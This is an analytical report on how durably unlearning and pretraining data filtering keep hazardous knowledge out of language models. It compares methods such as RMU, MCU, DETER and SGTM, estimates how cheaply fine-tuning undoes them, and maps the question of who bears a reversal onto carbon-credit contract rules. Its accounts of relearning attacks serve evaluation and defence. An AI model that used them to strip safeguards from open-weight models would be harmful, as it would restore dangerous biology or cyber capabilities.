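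Later assessments were less favorable. Deeb and Roger point out that TAR's own paper shows a weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. They also tested RepNoise, another defense against fine-tuning, and found that the protected model recovered as well as the original after they searched more widely for an effective attack.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-examined recent defenses, including TAR, and found that measured robustness could change with details as minor as the order of the training data. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) is similarly critical, as its title indicates. A long list of failed attacks is weak evidence that a defense will withstand an untried attack, even one that differs only slightly from the others.

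### Why relearning is so quick

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why so little fine-tuning restores so much unlearned knowledge. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, which represents each token at each layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The points for the forget set vary a lot along a few directions and only a little along the rest. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by variance, written σ_k² for direction *k*.

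High-variance directions in a model's representations carry features that many texts share, such as topic and sentence structure, while low-variance directions carry details specific to particular texts. Xiao and colleagues, who call the low-variance directions minor components, tracked representations through unlearning and relearning. The high-variance directions moved most during unlearning, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that movement. The low-variance directions moved little, but relearning reversed a much smaller share of their movement. The pattern was the same with RMU, NPO and several other methods.

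Their mathematical argument assumes that training changes the model only slightly. One unlearning step then shifts a text's representation by an amount proportional to the gradient of the unlearning loss, which measures how the loss changes as the representation changes. In RMU, that gradient is essentially the difference between the representation and a fixed random target. Since the target is the same for every text, the gradient varies most along the directions in which the representations vary most. After *T_u* unlearning steps, the average squared movement along direction *k* is

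$$\mathbb{E}\left[\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle^2\right] \propto T_u\,\sigma_k^2 + \text{a small noise term}$$

where *h_o* and *h_u* are the representations before and after unlearning, and *v_k* is the direction. Ignoring the noise, a direction with 100 times the variance moves about ten times as far.

Relearning is governed by the same variances. Each step closes a fraction of the remaining gap between the unlearned representation and the original one, and that fraction is proportional to σ_k². After *T* steps, the part of the gap that relearning has closed is

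$$\text{recovery along direction } k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on the model and the training.

Suppose *cσ_k²* is 0.1 for a high-variance direction. After 50 steps, relearning has reversed 99.3 percent of the movement in that direction. In a direction with one hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only 4.9 percent by then and would need 5,000 steps to reach 99.3 percent. Existing methods put most of their effect in high-variance directions, where an attacker can reverse it in the fewest steps.

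The formula on its own implies that every direction would recover eventually, so concentrating unlearning on minor components would only make recovery take more training. Xiao and colleagues also argue that attackers who have related texts, but not the missing ones, can't reconstruct the missing details by training longer. Details along minor components differ from text to text, so the updates from different texts largely cancel out. This cancellation gives no protection against an attacker who has the missing texts.

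The small-change approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. It is probably least reliable for long attacks, which a buyer of durable unlearning would worry about most. The formula also describes internal representations rather than test scores, which may recover at a different rate.

### Unlearning along minor components

Xiao and colleagues turned this explanation into a method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). It subtracts the shared part of each representation before calculating the unlearning loss:

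$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

Here *v₀* is the direction of the average representation, the other *v_k* are the directions with the highest variance, and *K* is the number of directions removed. The loss then acts mainly on the rest of the representation, so unlearning has to use directions in which changes are harder to reverse.

MCU can modify RMU or MLP Breaking, a loss from Sondej and Yang (2025). MLP Breaking targets the parts of each layer where researchers think the model stores facts and pushes their outputs away from the originals. Sondej and Yang also developed CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which filters shared directions out of each weight update. Developers can combine CIR with MCU because CIR changes the updates and MCU changes the loss.

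Xiao and colleagues used the held-out test from Deeb and Roger. The table shows their WMDP cyber results on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 57.6 percent on the cyber questions and 65.1 percent on MMLU before unlearning. All figures are percentages, and the recovered shares are calculated from the accuracies.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovered share | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
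| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90 | 52.8 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 45 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 82 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 45 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 18 | 64.7 |

RMU removed 28.9 points, and relearning restored 25.9 of them, or 90 percent. The best combination, which did far less damage to general knowledge than RMU, removed 31.7 points, and relearning restored 5.7 of them, or 18 percent. For this combination, the share restored was even smaller on the other two datasets, at 9 percent for WMDP biology and 12 percent for dates of historical events.

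MCU did little without CIR, as the rows for MLP Breaking with and without MCU show. To check that the benefit came specifically from removing high-variance directions, Xiao and colleagues tried removing the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead. Accuracy after relearning was then 36.9 or 37.6 percent, about the same as without MCU. This is good evidence for their explanation, at least on this model.

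The 18 percent figure probably makes MCU look somewhat better than it is. MLP Breaking with CIR scored 20.2 percent after unlearning, which is below chance, so part of its apparent recovery may just be a return to chance. Xiao and colleagues also compared versions that started from nearly equal scores, 23.6 percent without MCU and 23.9 percent with it. The recovered share was 45 percent without MCU and 26 percent with it, a smaller benefit than the table suggests.

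The test was also small. Only a fifth of the 203 cyber questions, or about 41, were held out, so each is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues chose *K* partly based on accuracy after relearning, the same quantity they report. The choice of *K* made little difference for cyber, where results ranged from 31.3 to 33.3 percent as *K* went from 2 to 32. But for biology, setting *K* to 2 gave 36.7 percent, worse than the 29.7 percent without MCU.

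The appendix reports an even better cyber result from replacing MCU with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose behavior changes little under small adjustments. The result was 28.5 percent after relearning, with a recovered share of 7 percent. But another row for that technique has identical numbers for the cyber and historical datasets, which suggests a copying error. Someone should repeat the comparison before a buyer relies on it.

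### What these results leave untested

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test MCU against adversarial prompts or quantization. Łucki and colleagues used prompts to recover knowledge from a model unlearned with RMU, so a buyer of a hosted model would need the adversarial prompt test as much as the relearning test.

The paper also tests one other attack, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned model to match the original's internal representations. The paper describes this as a stricter test than ordinary relearning, but it raised the best combination only to 28.7 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for ordinary relearning. Stronger attacks than either may exist. An attacker who had the original model would also have no need to repair the unlearned one.

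Besides Llama-3.1-8B, Xiao and colleagues tested two other small models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. With the best combination, relearning raised cyber accuracy from 22.4 to 24.3 percent on Gemma and from 29.0 to 36.4 percent on Qwen. Results that vary this much between models of similar size are a poor basis for predicting how a much larger one would behave. A larger model may also be better at inferring missing facts from related knowledge, which would raise its score even if unlearning had removed those facts.

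The held-out test deliberately excludes an attacker who teaches the model the missing material. Such teaching would work even on a model whose developer had filtered the pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes, but the effort required might differ, and a low score on the held-out test doesn't measure it. To put a price on durability, a buyer would need to know how much data, computing and money it takes to restore the model to a stated level of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues instead report the highest smoothed accuracy reached within a fixed amount of training.

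## How long knowledge stays out when it is kept from training

A developer who has not yet trained a model can leave hazardous text out of the training data instead of unlearning it later. The effect of this pretraining data filtering should last longer, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the missing material.

If this is right, fine-tuning on unrelated text should restore no knowledge, and fine-tuning on the hazardous text should take longer to instill the knowledge than it does with an unlearned model. Neither outcome is certain, because filters miss some documents and models can infer some facts from others.

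### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested both predictions. It did so by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data.

Their filter starts with a keyword search. The team used a language model to list technical terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier can then check the rest and reject only those that look hazardous, using less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. For most of the training data, however, the team skipped the classifier and rejected everything the keyword search had flagged, about 8.4 percent of documents.

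They also found that always choosing the longest answer on the WMDP biology test scores 46 percent, well above chance. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did no visible damage to their general knowledge.

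The first prediction held. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal representations of hazardous text.

The second prediction also held. The team fine-tuned the filtered models on hazardous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) and reports that the models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best post-training safeguards did.

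The team concede that 305 million tokens is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the attacker's main obstacle. Judging by what WMDP cost to create, they suggest that good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. But if the first attacker shared the dataset, later attackers would get it free.

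Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The team generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

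A document filter has to keep or reject a whole document, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. Short passages can matter, since GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to explain why they filter individual tokens.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighboring subject of biology. A classifier labeled each token as medical or not. In one version of token filtering, the model could still read the medical tokens but did not train on predicting them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaced them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

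The largest model trained with token removal, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth as much computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. These figures measure how little the filtered models had learned about medicine, and a buyer should not read them as the amount of computing needed to teach them medicine.

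Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning took much less training. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, and token removal required 13 times as many. Knowledge the models had never learned therefore took more training to restore than knowledge removed by RMU, but how much more depended heavily on how thorough the filter was.

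### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Thorough filtering needs accurate labels, which are expensive for billions of documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) is a proposed training method that reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Text labeled as belonging to that subject changes only the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Once the reserved part has specialized, unlabeled text on the same subject tends to change it too, so labeling mistakes do less damage than they would if the developer filtered the training data.

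Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. After SGTM, it took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the ordinary model's performance on biology text. It took 85 or 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was, and 13 million after RMU. SGTM made training on general knowledge about 6 percent less efficient.

A related method, GRAM, adds a separate module for each sensitive subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies it to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After one training run, the developer can serve the model with any combination of subjects, whereas filtering needs a new run for each combination. When half the documents had no labels, GRAM with the relevant modules removed performed on the unwanted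 subjects like an ordinary model given 60 percent of its training, while a filtered model performed like one given 85 percent.

However, switching a module back on restores the knowledge, so a developer could not include the modules in an open-weight release. The same is true of unlearning adapters. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

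### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with suppression during training. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20 percent of all training tokens, and used the most strongly medical quarter of that material as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one extra step made the model worse at predicting those examples.

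The table shows how many million tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting papers from PubMed, a database of medical research.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
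| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data. The RMU column shows that unlearning added little to the filter's durability. It doesn't show how suppressed knowledge compares with knowledge the model never learned, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data.

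In another experiment, Glarou and Jaggi found that a model's initial score can be a poor guide to its durability. The optimizer, the part of the training software that sets the size of each update, keeps running averages of past updates. They compared sharing these averages between ordinary training and suppression with keeping them separate. In a 113-million-weight model, sharing them raised the error on medical text by 10.99, against 0.47 with separate averages. Yet both versions needed about 1.6 times as many tokens to restore as filtering alone. The shared version would have looked much safer in a test before fine-tuning, but it was no more durable and had lost far more of its biology knowledge.

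Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and they changed the suppression strength and the token-filtering rate at the largest size. The evidence that DETER's advantage grows with model size is therefore still tentative.

### What recovery costs in dollars

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) quantifies what it takes to recover knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. The team includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights.

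The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins and compared them with unfiltered models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99 percent as much for non-viral mutations.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins reversed the effect of filtering at little cost. The largest model needed 12 to 20 hours on an H100, a common data-center chip, to match the unfiltered model's ability to predict viral sequences. That costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Matching its ability to predict mutation effects took less than half as much computing, roughly $16 to $23 at the same rate, so the cost of recovery depends on which ability is measured under the contract.

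The computing needed for recovery also depends on which viruses the test includes. In the 650-million-weight model, sequence prediction for pathogens of concern recovered with about a third of the computing needed for a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Prediction for influenza A had already recovered by the first measurement. An average for a whole subject could hide that the part that worries the buyer most takes much less computing to recover.

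The protein models also complicate the first prediction. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, and it closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind. Even so, a skill practiced on permitted material can evidently carry over to material that was filtered out. Facts about a particular virus are less likely to return this way, which may be why Wikipedia text had no such effect on the *Deep Ignorance* models.

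Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that somebody could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100. They calculate that one of the original fine-tuning runs took about 10 hours on an H200 chip, which would cost $50 at $5 an hour. Their estimate assumes that training on 305 million tokens is enough to restore the knowledge, but the *Deep Ignorance* team report that their models resisted that amount. So $50 is the price of the longest attack anyone has reported on these models. Full recovery may cost more, though even a run ten times as long would cost only about $500.

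Undoing DETER would cost even less, about four cents. That figure is for 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning on a model with 1.03 billion weights, at the protein study's prices and with the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token.

These prices exclude the cost of finding and preparing the data. That cost adds little for viral proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but it might be most of the total for the foundation's virology model. In that case, the protection the foundation buys would come mainly from the difficulty of obtaining the right text, which neither the supplier nor the developer controls.

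### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank these results and choose the method with the largest number.

| Study | Subject left out | Largest model tested (weights) | What counted as recovery | Fine-tuning required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | No fixed target; accuracy on test questions | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
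| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Unfiltered model's error on medical text | 1.5 times RMU (documents), 13 times (token removal) |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | Ordinary model's error on biology text | 85–92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Unfiltered model's error on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens (filtering), 2.09 million (DETER) |
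| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Unfiltered model's performance on viral proteins | Less than 1.4 billion tokens |

The table lists document filtering at both 85 million tokens and 0.10 million. Most of this difference must come from the set-up, since the filter could hardly be 850 times better in one study than in the other. Shilov and colleagues compared their models with one trained directly on Wikipedia's biology articles. The unfiltered model in the DETER study had learned medicine from educational web pages, while the attacker trained on PubMed papers, the same kind of text as the test, so much of the attacker's gain may have been familiarity with how medical papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the settings that reached the target with the fewest tokens, and a less careful attacker would need more.

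A model can also match the unfiltered model's error on a text without regaining its abilities. At the end of the longest attacks, the DETER models still did worse than the filtered ones on medical exam questions, although their error on PubMed papers had reached the target well before then. DETER's recovery cost could therefore be higher than the table shows if a contract defined recovery by exam performance.

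Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. Three studies compared models that never learned a subject with models that learned it and then had it suppressed. Recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after suppression in Rathi and Radford's study, and about seven times as many in Shilov and colleagues' study. *Deep Ignorance* reports a more than tenfold advantage for filtering. All three support the claim that missing knowledge takes more training to restore than suppressed knowledge, but they don't support any particular multiple that a supplier could promise.

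### Whether larger models cost more to restore

These experiments used small models, so a buyer needs to know how the results change with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues reported the opposite.

Some of this disagreement comes from the units. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, as developers normally do, so a constant number of recovery tokens would still be a smaller share of a larger model's training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, so the share could fall only if the number of recovery tokens fell.

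In the filtering column of the DETER table, the trend in how hard knowledge is to recover depends heavily on the unit used. Between the smallest and largest models, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million. The computing needed rose about sevenfold, because each token takes more computing to process in a larger model. But pretraining computing rose about 80-fold, so the computing needed for recovery, as a fraction of pretraining computing, fell roughly twelvefold.

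Some of the disagreement is real, because model size has two opposing effects on recovery. Larger models learn faster from each fine-tuning step, but filtering leaves them further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. In the protein models, the larger gap had the stronger effect, and the number of tokens needed for recovery rose roughly two- to fourfold between 150 and 650 million weights. In the filtered models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, faster learning slightly outweighed the larger gap.

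The protein trend is less clear for the largest models. Recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billion billion arithmetic operations) at 650 million weights and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues report that the larger model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token, so it needed between a quarter fewer tokens and about 40 percent more. The number of tokens needed may therefore not have risen at all between those two sizes.

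Roland and colleagues followed the trend up to 5 billion weights for both filtering and GRAM. They gave every model the same 0.5 million tokens of fine-tuning, and larger models regained less of the missing knowledge. This suggests that larger models need more tokens for full recovery, though they did not measure this. They expected some of the effect, because a fixed number of tokens is a smaller share of a larger model's training. Their scaling experiment kept virology in the model and removed the other three subjects, so it provides no direct evidence about the foundation's case.

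Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of recovering the knowledge could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If only the cost per token grew, recovering it in a model 100 times the size of their largest would take about $8,000 in computing. That would deter a casual user, but it is far less than the cost of training such a model. The price would be higher if the number of tokens also grew, but nobody has published a measurement at that size.

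## Which events count as a reversal

An unlearning contract has to settle who pays if someone restores the knowledge that was removed from the model. Carbon markets use two distinctions to settle the equivalent question. The first separates reversals from over-crediting, which is payment for a result the supplier never achieved, no matter when the failure is discovered. The second separates avoidable reversals, which the project could have prevented, from unavoidable ones, like most wildfires.

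### Who pays for a failed carbon credit

According to Gupton and colleagues, the standards body usually covers unavoidable reversals from a buffer pool, a reserve of credits withheld from many projects. The project developer covers avoidable reversals, such as losses from poor management, by giving up unsold credits or buying new ones. If the developer can't afford this, the standards body will probably bear the cost. Standards bodies define avoidable and unavoidable reversals differently, so an unlearning contract would need its own definitions.

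The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization's *Options for addressing the risk of non-permanence for land-based mitigation* (2024) explains why the cause of a reversal matters. Natural disturbances strike partly at random, so a pool can in principle insure against them. But a landowner who would profit from clearing the forest has little reason to prevent the loss, and that risk may be uninsurable. Carbon programs therefore typically require landowners to compensate for intentional reversals.

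The California Air Resources Board (CARB) applies both distinctions to the credits companies use under the state's emissions cap. The latest amendments took effect on September 1, 2026, according to CARB's *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation* (2026). The table shows how CARB divides the cost.

| What went wrong | Who replaces the credits | Time limit |
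|---|---|---|
| The project overstated its result by more than 5 percent | The company that used the credits, or the project operator if that company has closed | Eight years from issue, or three after a second independent check |
| The forest owner caused the loss | The forest owner, with the buffer pool covering any shortfall | The project must keep monitoring for 100 years after its last credit |
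| Fire, pests or disease caused the loss | The buffer pool | The same |

If a project's result is overstated by more than 5 percent, CARB can cancel all the excess credits, including those within the first 5 percent. A project that received 104 credits for 100 tons keeps them all, but one that received 110 can lose 10. CARB can also invalidate credits if the project broke environmental or safety laws, or if another program issued credits for the same area and period. It cannot invalidate them because of a forest reversal or an update to the measuring protocol.

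The eight years used to start at the end of the period in which the project stored the carbon. CARB staff pointed out that forest projects may put off verification for up to six years, so much of that time could have passed before the credits existed. The eight years now start when CARB issues the credits. The second check, which shortens them to three, must now come from a different firm and a team with no members in common with the first, so that the new firm can't hire the old verifiers.

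The user of a faulty credit must replace it, even when somebody else made the error. One likely reason is that the user is a company with a legal duty to cover its emissions, which the regulator can enforce whatever the project does. For forest credits issued until July 1, 2014, the forest owner had to replace them instead. A foundation that buys unlearning has no such duty, so it would want the seller to bear the cost of over-crediting.

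CARB's *Offset Credit Invalidation* lists only six investigations since 2013, five of them at dairies and none at a forest. The list doesn't show how often over-crediting occurs, because it includes only the cases that CARB investigated.

### A later test finds that the knowledge was never removed

Suppose a tester runs the held-out relearning test on the foundation's model a year after delivery. Fine-tuning on one group of facts, *T*, brings back answers about an unrelated group, *V*. The argument that this is over-crediting, and not a reversal, has five premises:

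1. A reversal can happen only if the supplier first achieved the result.
2. Training on *T* cannot teach a model the answers in *V*.
3. If the answers come back anyway, they must have come from the weights.
4. The tester used the same file that the supplier delivered.
5. The supplier had sold a model whose weights no longer contained the answers.

The certificate was therefore wrong on the day of delivery. The certified result never existed, so no event during the year could have undone it.

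The first premise is the definition. The second holds only to the extent that the facts are independent. Even with invented birthdays, the model that Deeb and Roger trained scored slightly above chance on the group it had never seen. A gain of a few points is therefore weak evidence, while a return to nearly the original score is strong evidence. The third premise allows for the possibility that the model worked out some answers in *V* from material that the supplier was never asked to remove. In that case, the supplier could have removed every document on the list without removing the capability. The parties can easily establish the fourth premise by recording a digital fingerprint of the file.

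Most disputes would be about the fifth premise. In the opening example, the tester certified only that the model did no better than guessing on questions about dangerous viruses. That was true, and it is still true of the unmodified file. Under that wording, the foundation received the suppression it paid for. It would have a claim for over-crediting only if the contract had promised that the knowledge would not come back under a stated amount of fine-tuning on other material.

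A supplier might also cite the exemption for protocol updates. If the original certificate didn't require a relearning test, the supplier could argue that the buyer is applying a new standard to an old delivery. This defense is reasonable when the contract lists procedures, such as a set of attacks to run. It is much weaker when the contract specifies a quantity, such as the recovered share that the best available attack can reach within a fixed budget, because a better attack then gives a more accurate measurement of that quantity. Buyers should prefer a quantity, though suppliers would presumably charge more for taking on the risk of attacks that nobody has invented.

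In the cyber results from Xiao and colleagues, RMU appeared to remove 28.9 points of accuracy, but only 3.0 were still gone after relearning. Their best combination appeared to remove 31.7 points, and 26.0 were still gone. Both initial figures overstate the removal by more than California's threshold of 5 percent. But 5 percent of 26.0 is 1.3 points, less than a single question on that test was worth, so a contract with a tolerance this strict would need a much longer test.

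### The developer's own work restores the knowledge

The developer might fine-tune the model for customer service or quantize it to save memory, and find that it answers virology questions again. If the contract promised only that the model would behave as if it lacked the knowledge, this is an avoidable reversal, because the developer chose to make the change and could have tested the new file before releasing it.

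If the contract promised removal, fault depends on what made the virology knowledge reappear. Quantization adds no information, so any virology that appears afterward must already have been in the weights. The same is true of fine-tuning on customer service transcripts, unless they contain virology. In both cases, the developer's work exposed a defect in what the supplier delivered. But if the developer trained the model on new web pages that included virology papers, the developer taught it the subject again and is at fault even if the unlearning was perfect.

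Both causes can be present at once, especially when the supplier and the developer are separate firms. California faces a similar problem when a forest owner logs an area that later burns. CARB requires evidence, such as satellite data, that separates the timing and effect of the two events. If both affect the same area in the same reporting period, the buffer pool covers the fire loss only if a verifier confirms that the fire came after the logging and that the estimate of the fire's share is conservative. For a model, the equivalent would be keeping a copy of every version. A tester could then run the relearning test on the file as delivered to measure how much of the knowledge was present before the developer changed anything.

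CARB also makes a new forest owner liable for whatever the previous owner still owes. A similar clause would matter to a buyer if another company acquired the developer or took over the model.

### An outsider fine-tunes a downloaded copy

An outsider fine-tuning a downloaded copy is only partly comparable to a wildfire. The developer can't prevent it, but an attacker can choose the least durable model, whereas lightning isn't aimed at the driest forest. Once many people have the weights, it's also close to certain that some of them will fine-tune the model, if only for harmless reasons.

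The developer also decides whether to release the weights. If the funder agreed to an open release, it accepted the risk that outsiders would reverse the unlearning, and the developer is not at fault when one does. But if the contract required a hosted model and the developer released the weights anyway, the reversal was avoidable. Theft of the weights is harder to classify. Gupton and colleagues count illegal logging among the management failures that put credits at risk, which suggests that a developer with poor security should be liable too.

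Whether an outsider's training counts as a reversal also depends on the data used. Łucki and colleagues undid most of RMU's effect by training on ten harmless examples. Those examples could not have taught the model virology, so it must have still had that knowledge. A buyer who had paid for removal could therefore claim over-crediting, while one who had paid for lasting suppression could claim a reversal.

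The hard case is one in which an outsider collects thousands of virology papers and uses them to teach the model the whole subject. The model then has the knowledge that the foundation paid to remove. But the same papers would have taught a model that had never learned any virology, so the outsider's success doesn't show that the unlearning was defective.

### Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

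Carbon accounting deals with the same difficulty by measuring losses against a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project. In FAO's simplest example, a plot of land would hold 5 tons of carbon dioxide without planting. Planting trees raises this to 50 tons, so the project has added 45. If a fire then reduces the total to 20 tons, the project has still added 15, and the reversal is 30.

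In 2021, a wildfire in southern Oregon burned more than 40,000 hectares belonging to a project with California credits, releasing about 3.3 million tons of carbon dioxide. Only about 1 million tons counted as a reversal, because the other 2.3 million came from trees in the baseline, which would have stood there, and presumably burned, without the project.

For unlearning, the corresponding baseline is a model that never had the knowledge. Let *C_u* be the cost of bringing the unlearned model to a stated level of accuracy, and *C_n* the cost of bringing the never-trained model to the same level. The seller would be liable for an outsider's fine-tuning only if

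$$\frac{C_u}{C_n} < 1 - m$$

where *m* is a margin for measurement error. If the unlearned model costs as much to teach as one that never knew the subject, the buyer has received everything that removal can provide. If it costs much less, something was left behind.

RMU would fail this test on the published numbers. In the biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the ratio was about 15 percent measured against a filtered model. In the medical experiment by Rathi and Radford, it was about 67 percent measured against a model trained on filtered documents, but only 8 percent against one trained with token removal. The contract must therefore define "never had the knowledge." The natural choice is a model trained without the documents in the forget set, since unlearning is meant to reproduce that model.

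To compare the two models fairly, a tester would use the same data and target for both and search equally hard for good training settings for each. The tester should also check that both models learn a harmless subject at about the same speed. Otherwise a supplier could pass the test by damaging the unlearned model until it learned everything slowly.

The biggest practical problem is getting the control. Training a second large model without the removed data costs as much as a full training run, and a developer who had such a model could simply release it instead of the unlearned one. The supplier could demonstrate its method on a pair of small models, but evidence on how recovery changes with size is too mixed to extrapolate with confidence. Another possible control is a set of virology facts published after the model's training data ends. If the model relearns the removed facts much faster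 than it learns new ones of similar difficulty, some trace probably remains. This comparison would be cheap, but matching the difficulty would take care, and the method needs testing before a contract relies on it.

### Whether the source of the knowledge should matter

A funder may object that someone who gets a model's help with a dangerous virus is equally dangerous whether the answer came from knowledge that unlearning failed to remove or from new papers. Carbon markets seem to support this objection, since their buffer pools replace tons of carbon lost to fires that were nobody's fault.

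The objection is right about the harm, since all 3.3 million tons of carbon dioxide from the Oregon fire affected the atmosphere. But the pool covered only the tons that the project had added. A wildfire is compensated even though nobody caused it, because it destroys something the buyer paid for. A full course of new virology training destroys nothing the buyer paid for, because the buyer never paid to make the model unable to learn.

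The limit also makes practical sense. A supplier can use a better method to reduce the risk that knowledge remains in the weights, but it can do little to stop a determined stranger from teaching the model from scratch. Making the supplier pay for such reteaching would raise the price without making the model safer.

A removal contract would not compensate for harm that results from a full course of new training. A funder worried mainly about the final harm could pay separately for tamper resistance, which aims to make the removed knowledge harder to teach to the model than to one that never had it, or could require the developer to keep the model hosted.

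### The same help becomes available elsewhere

Help from outside the model does not count as a reversal. A user might get the missing virology knowledge from a search engine, a paper pasted into the prompt, or another model, but none of these changes the unlearned model's weights. This follows the practice of most carbon programs, which, according to FAO, count as reversals only changes in the reservoir that the project targets and account for other emissions separately.

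How to classify a prompt that contains the missing information depends on what the contract covers. From the start, the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could answer questions about an abstract included in the prompt. If the seller promised that users could get no dangerous help from the model under any circumstances, the promise was false on delivery, and the buyer has a case for over-crediting. If the contract covers a whole hosted service and the developer later connects it to a search engine, the developer has caused an avoidable reversal of the service, even though the model is unchanged.

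A rival model with the same knowledge is a harder case, because it reduces the benefit of the unlearning but leaves the unlearned model as the seller delivered it. The funder also knows when it signs that other developers will release models, so it is better to reassess the benefit before paying for another period than to count the rival as a reversal. Some forest programs similarly set a new baseline every five years for future credits. A funder could still argue from the carbon baseline that the rival should count. In one of FAO's examples, a project slows deforestation, but after 30 years the forest in the baseline scenario is almost gone and its emissions stop. The project's emissions continue, so its advantage shrinks and the accounts show a reversal, even without a fire. However, the project in that example is still losing trees, while the unlearned model has not changed.

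### Detecting and repairing a loss

Forest fires are easy to detect. CARB treats the day a wildfire is contained as the date of discovery, based on official fire records where a state agency oversees containment. The project then has two months to report the loss. Projects also report every year and undergo verification at least every six years. If a project with a reversal goes eight years without a successful verification, CARB can estimate the size of the loss and decide whether it was intentional.

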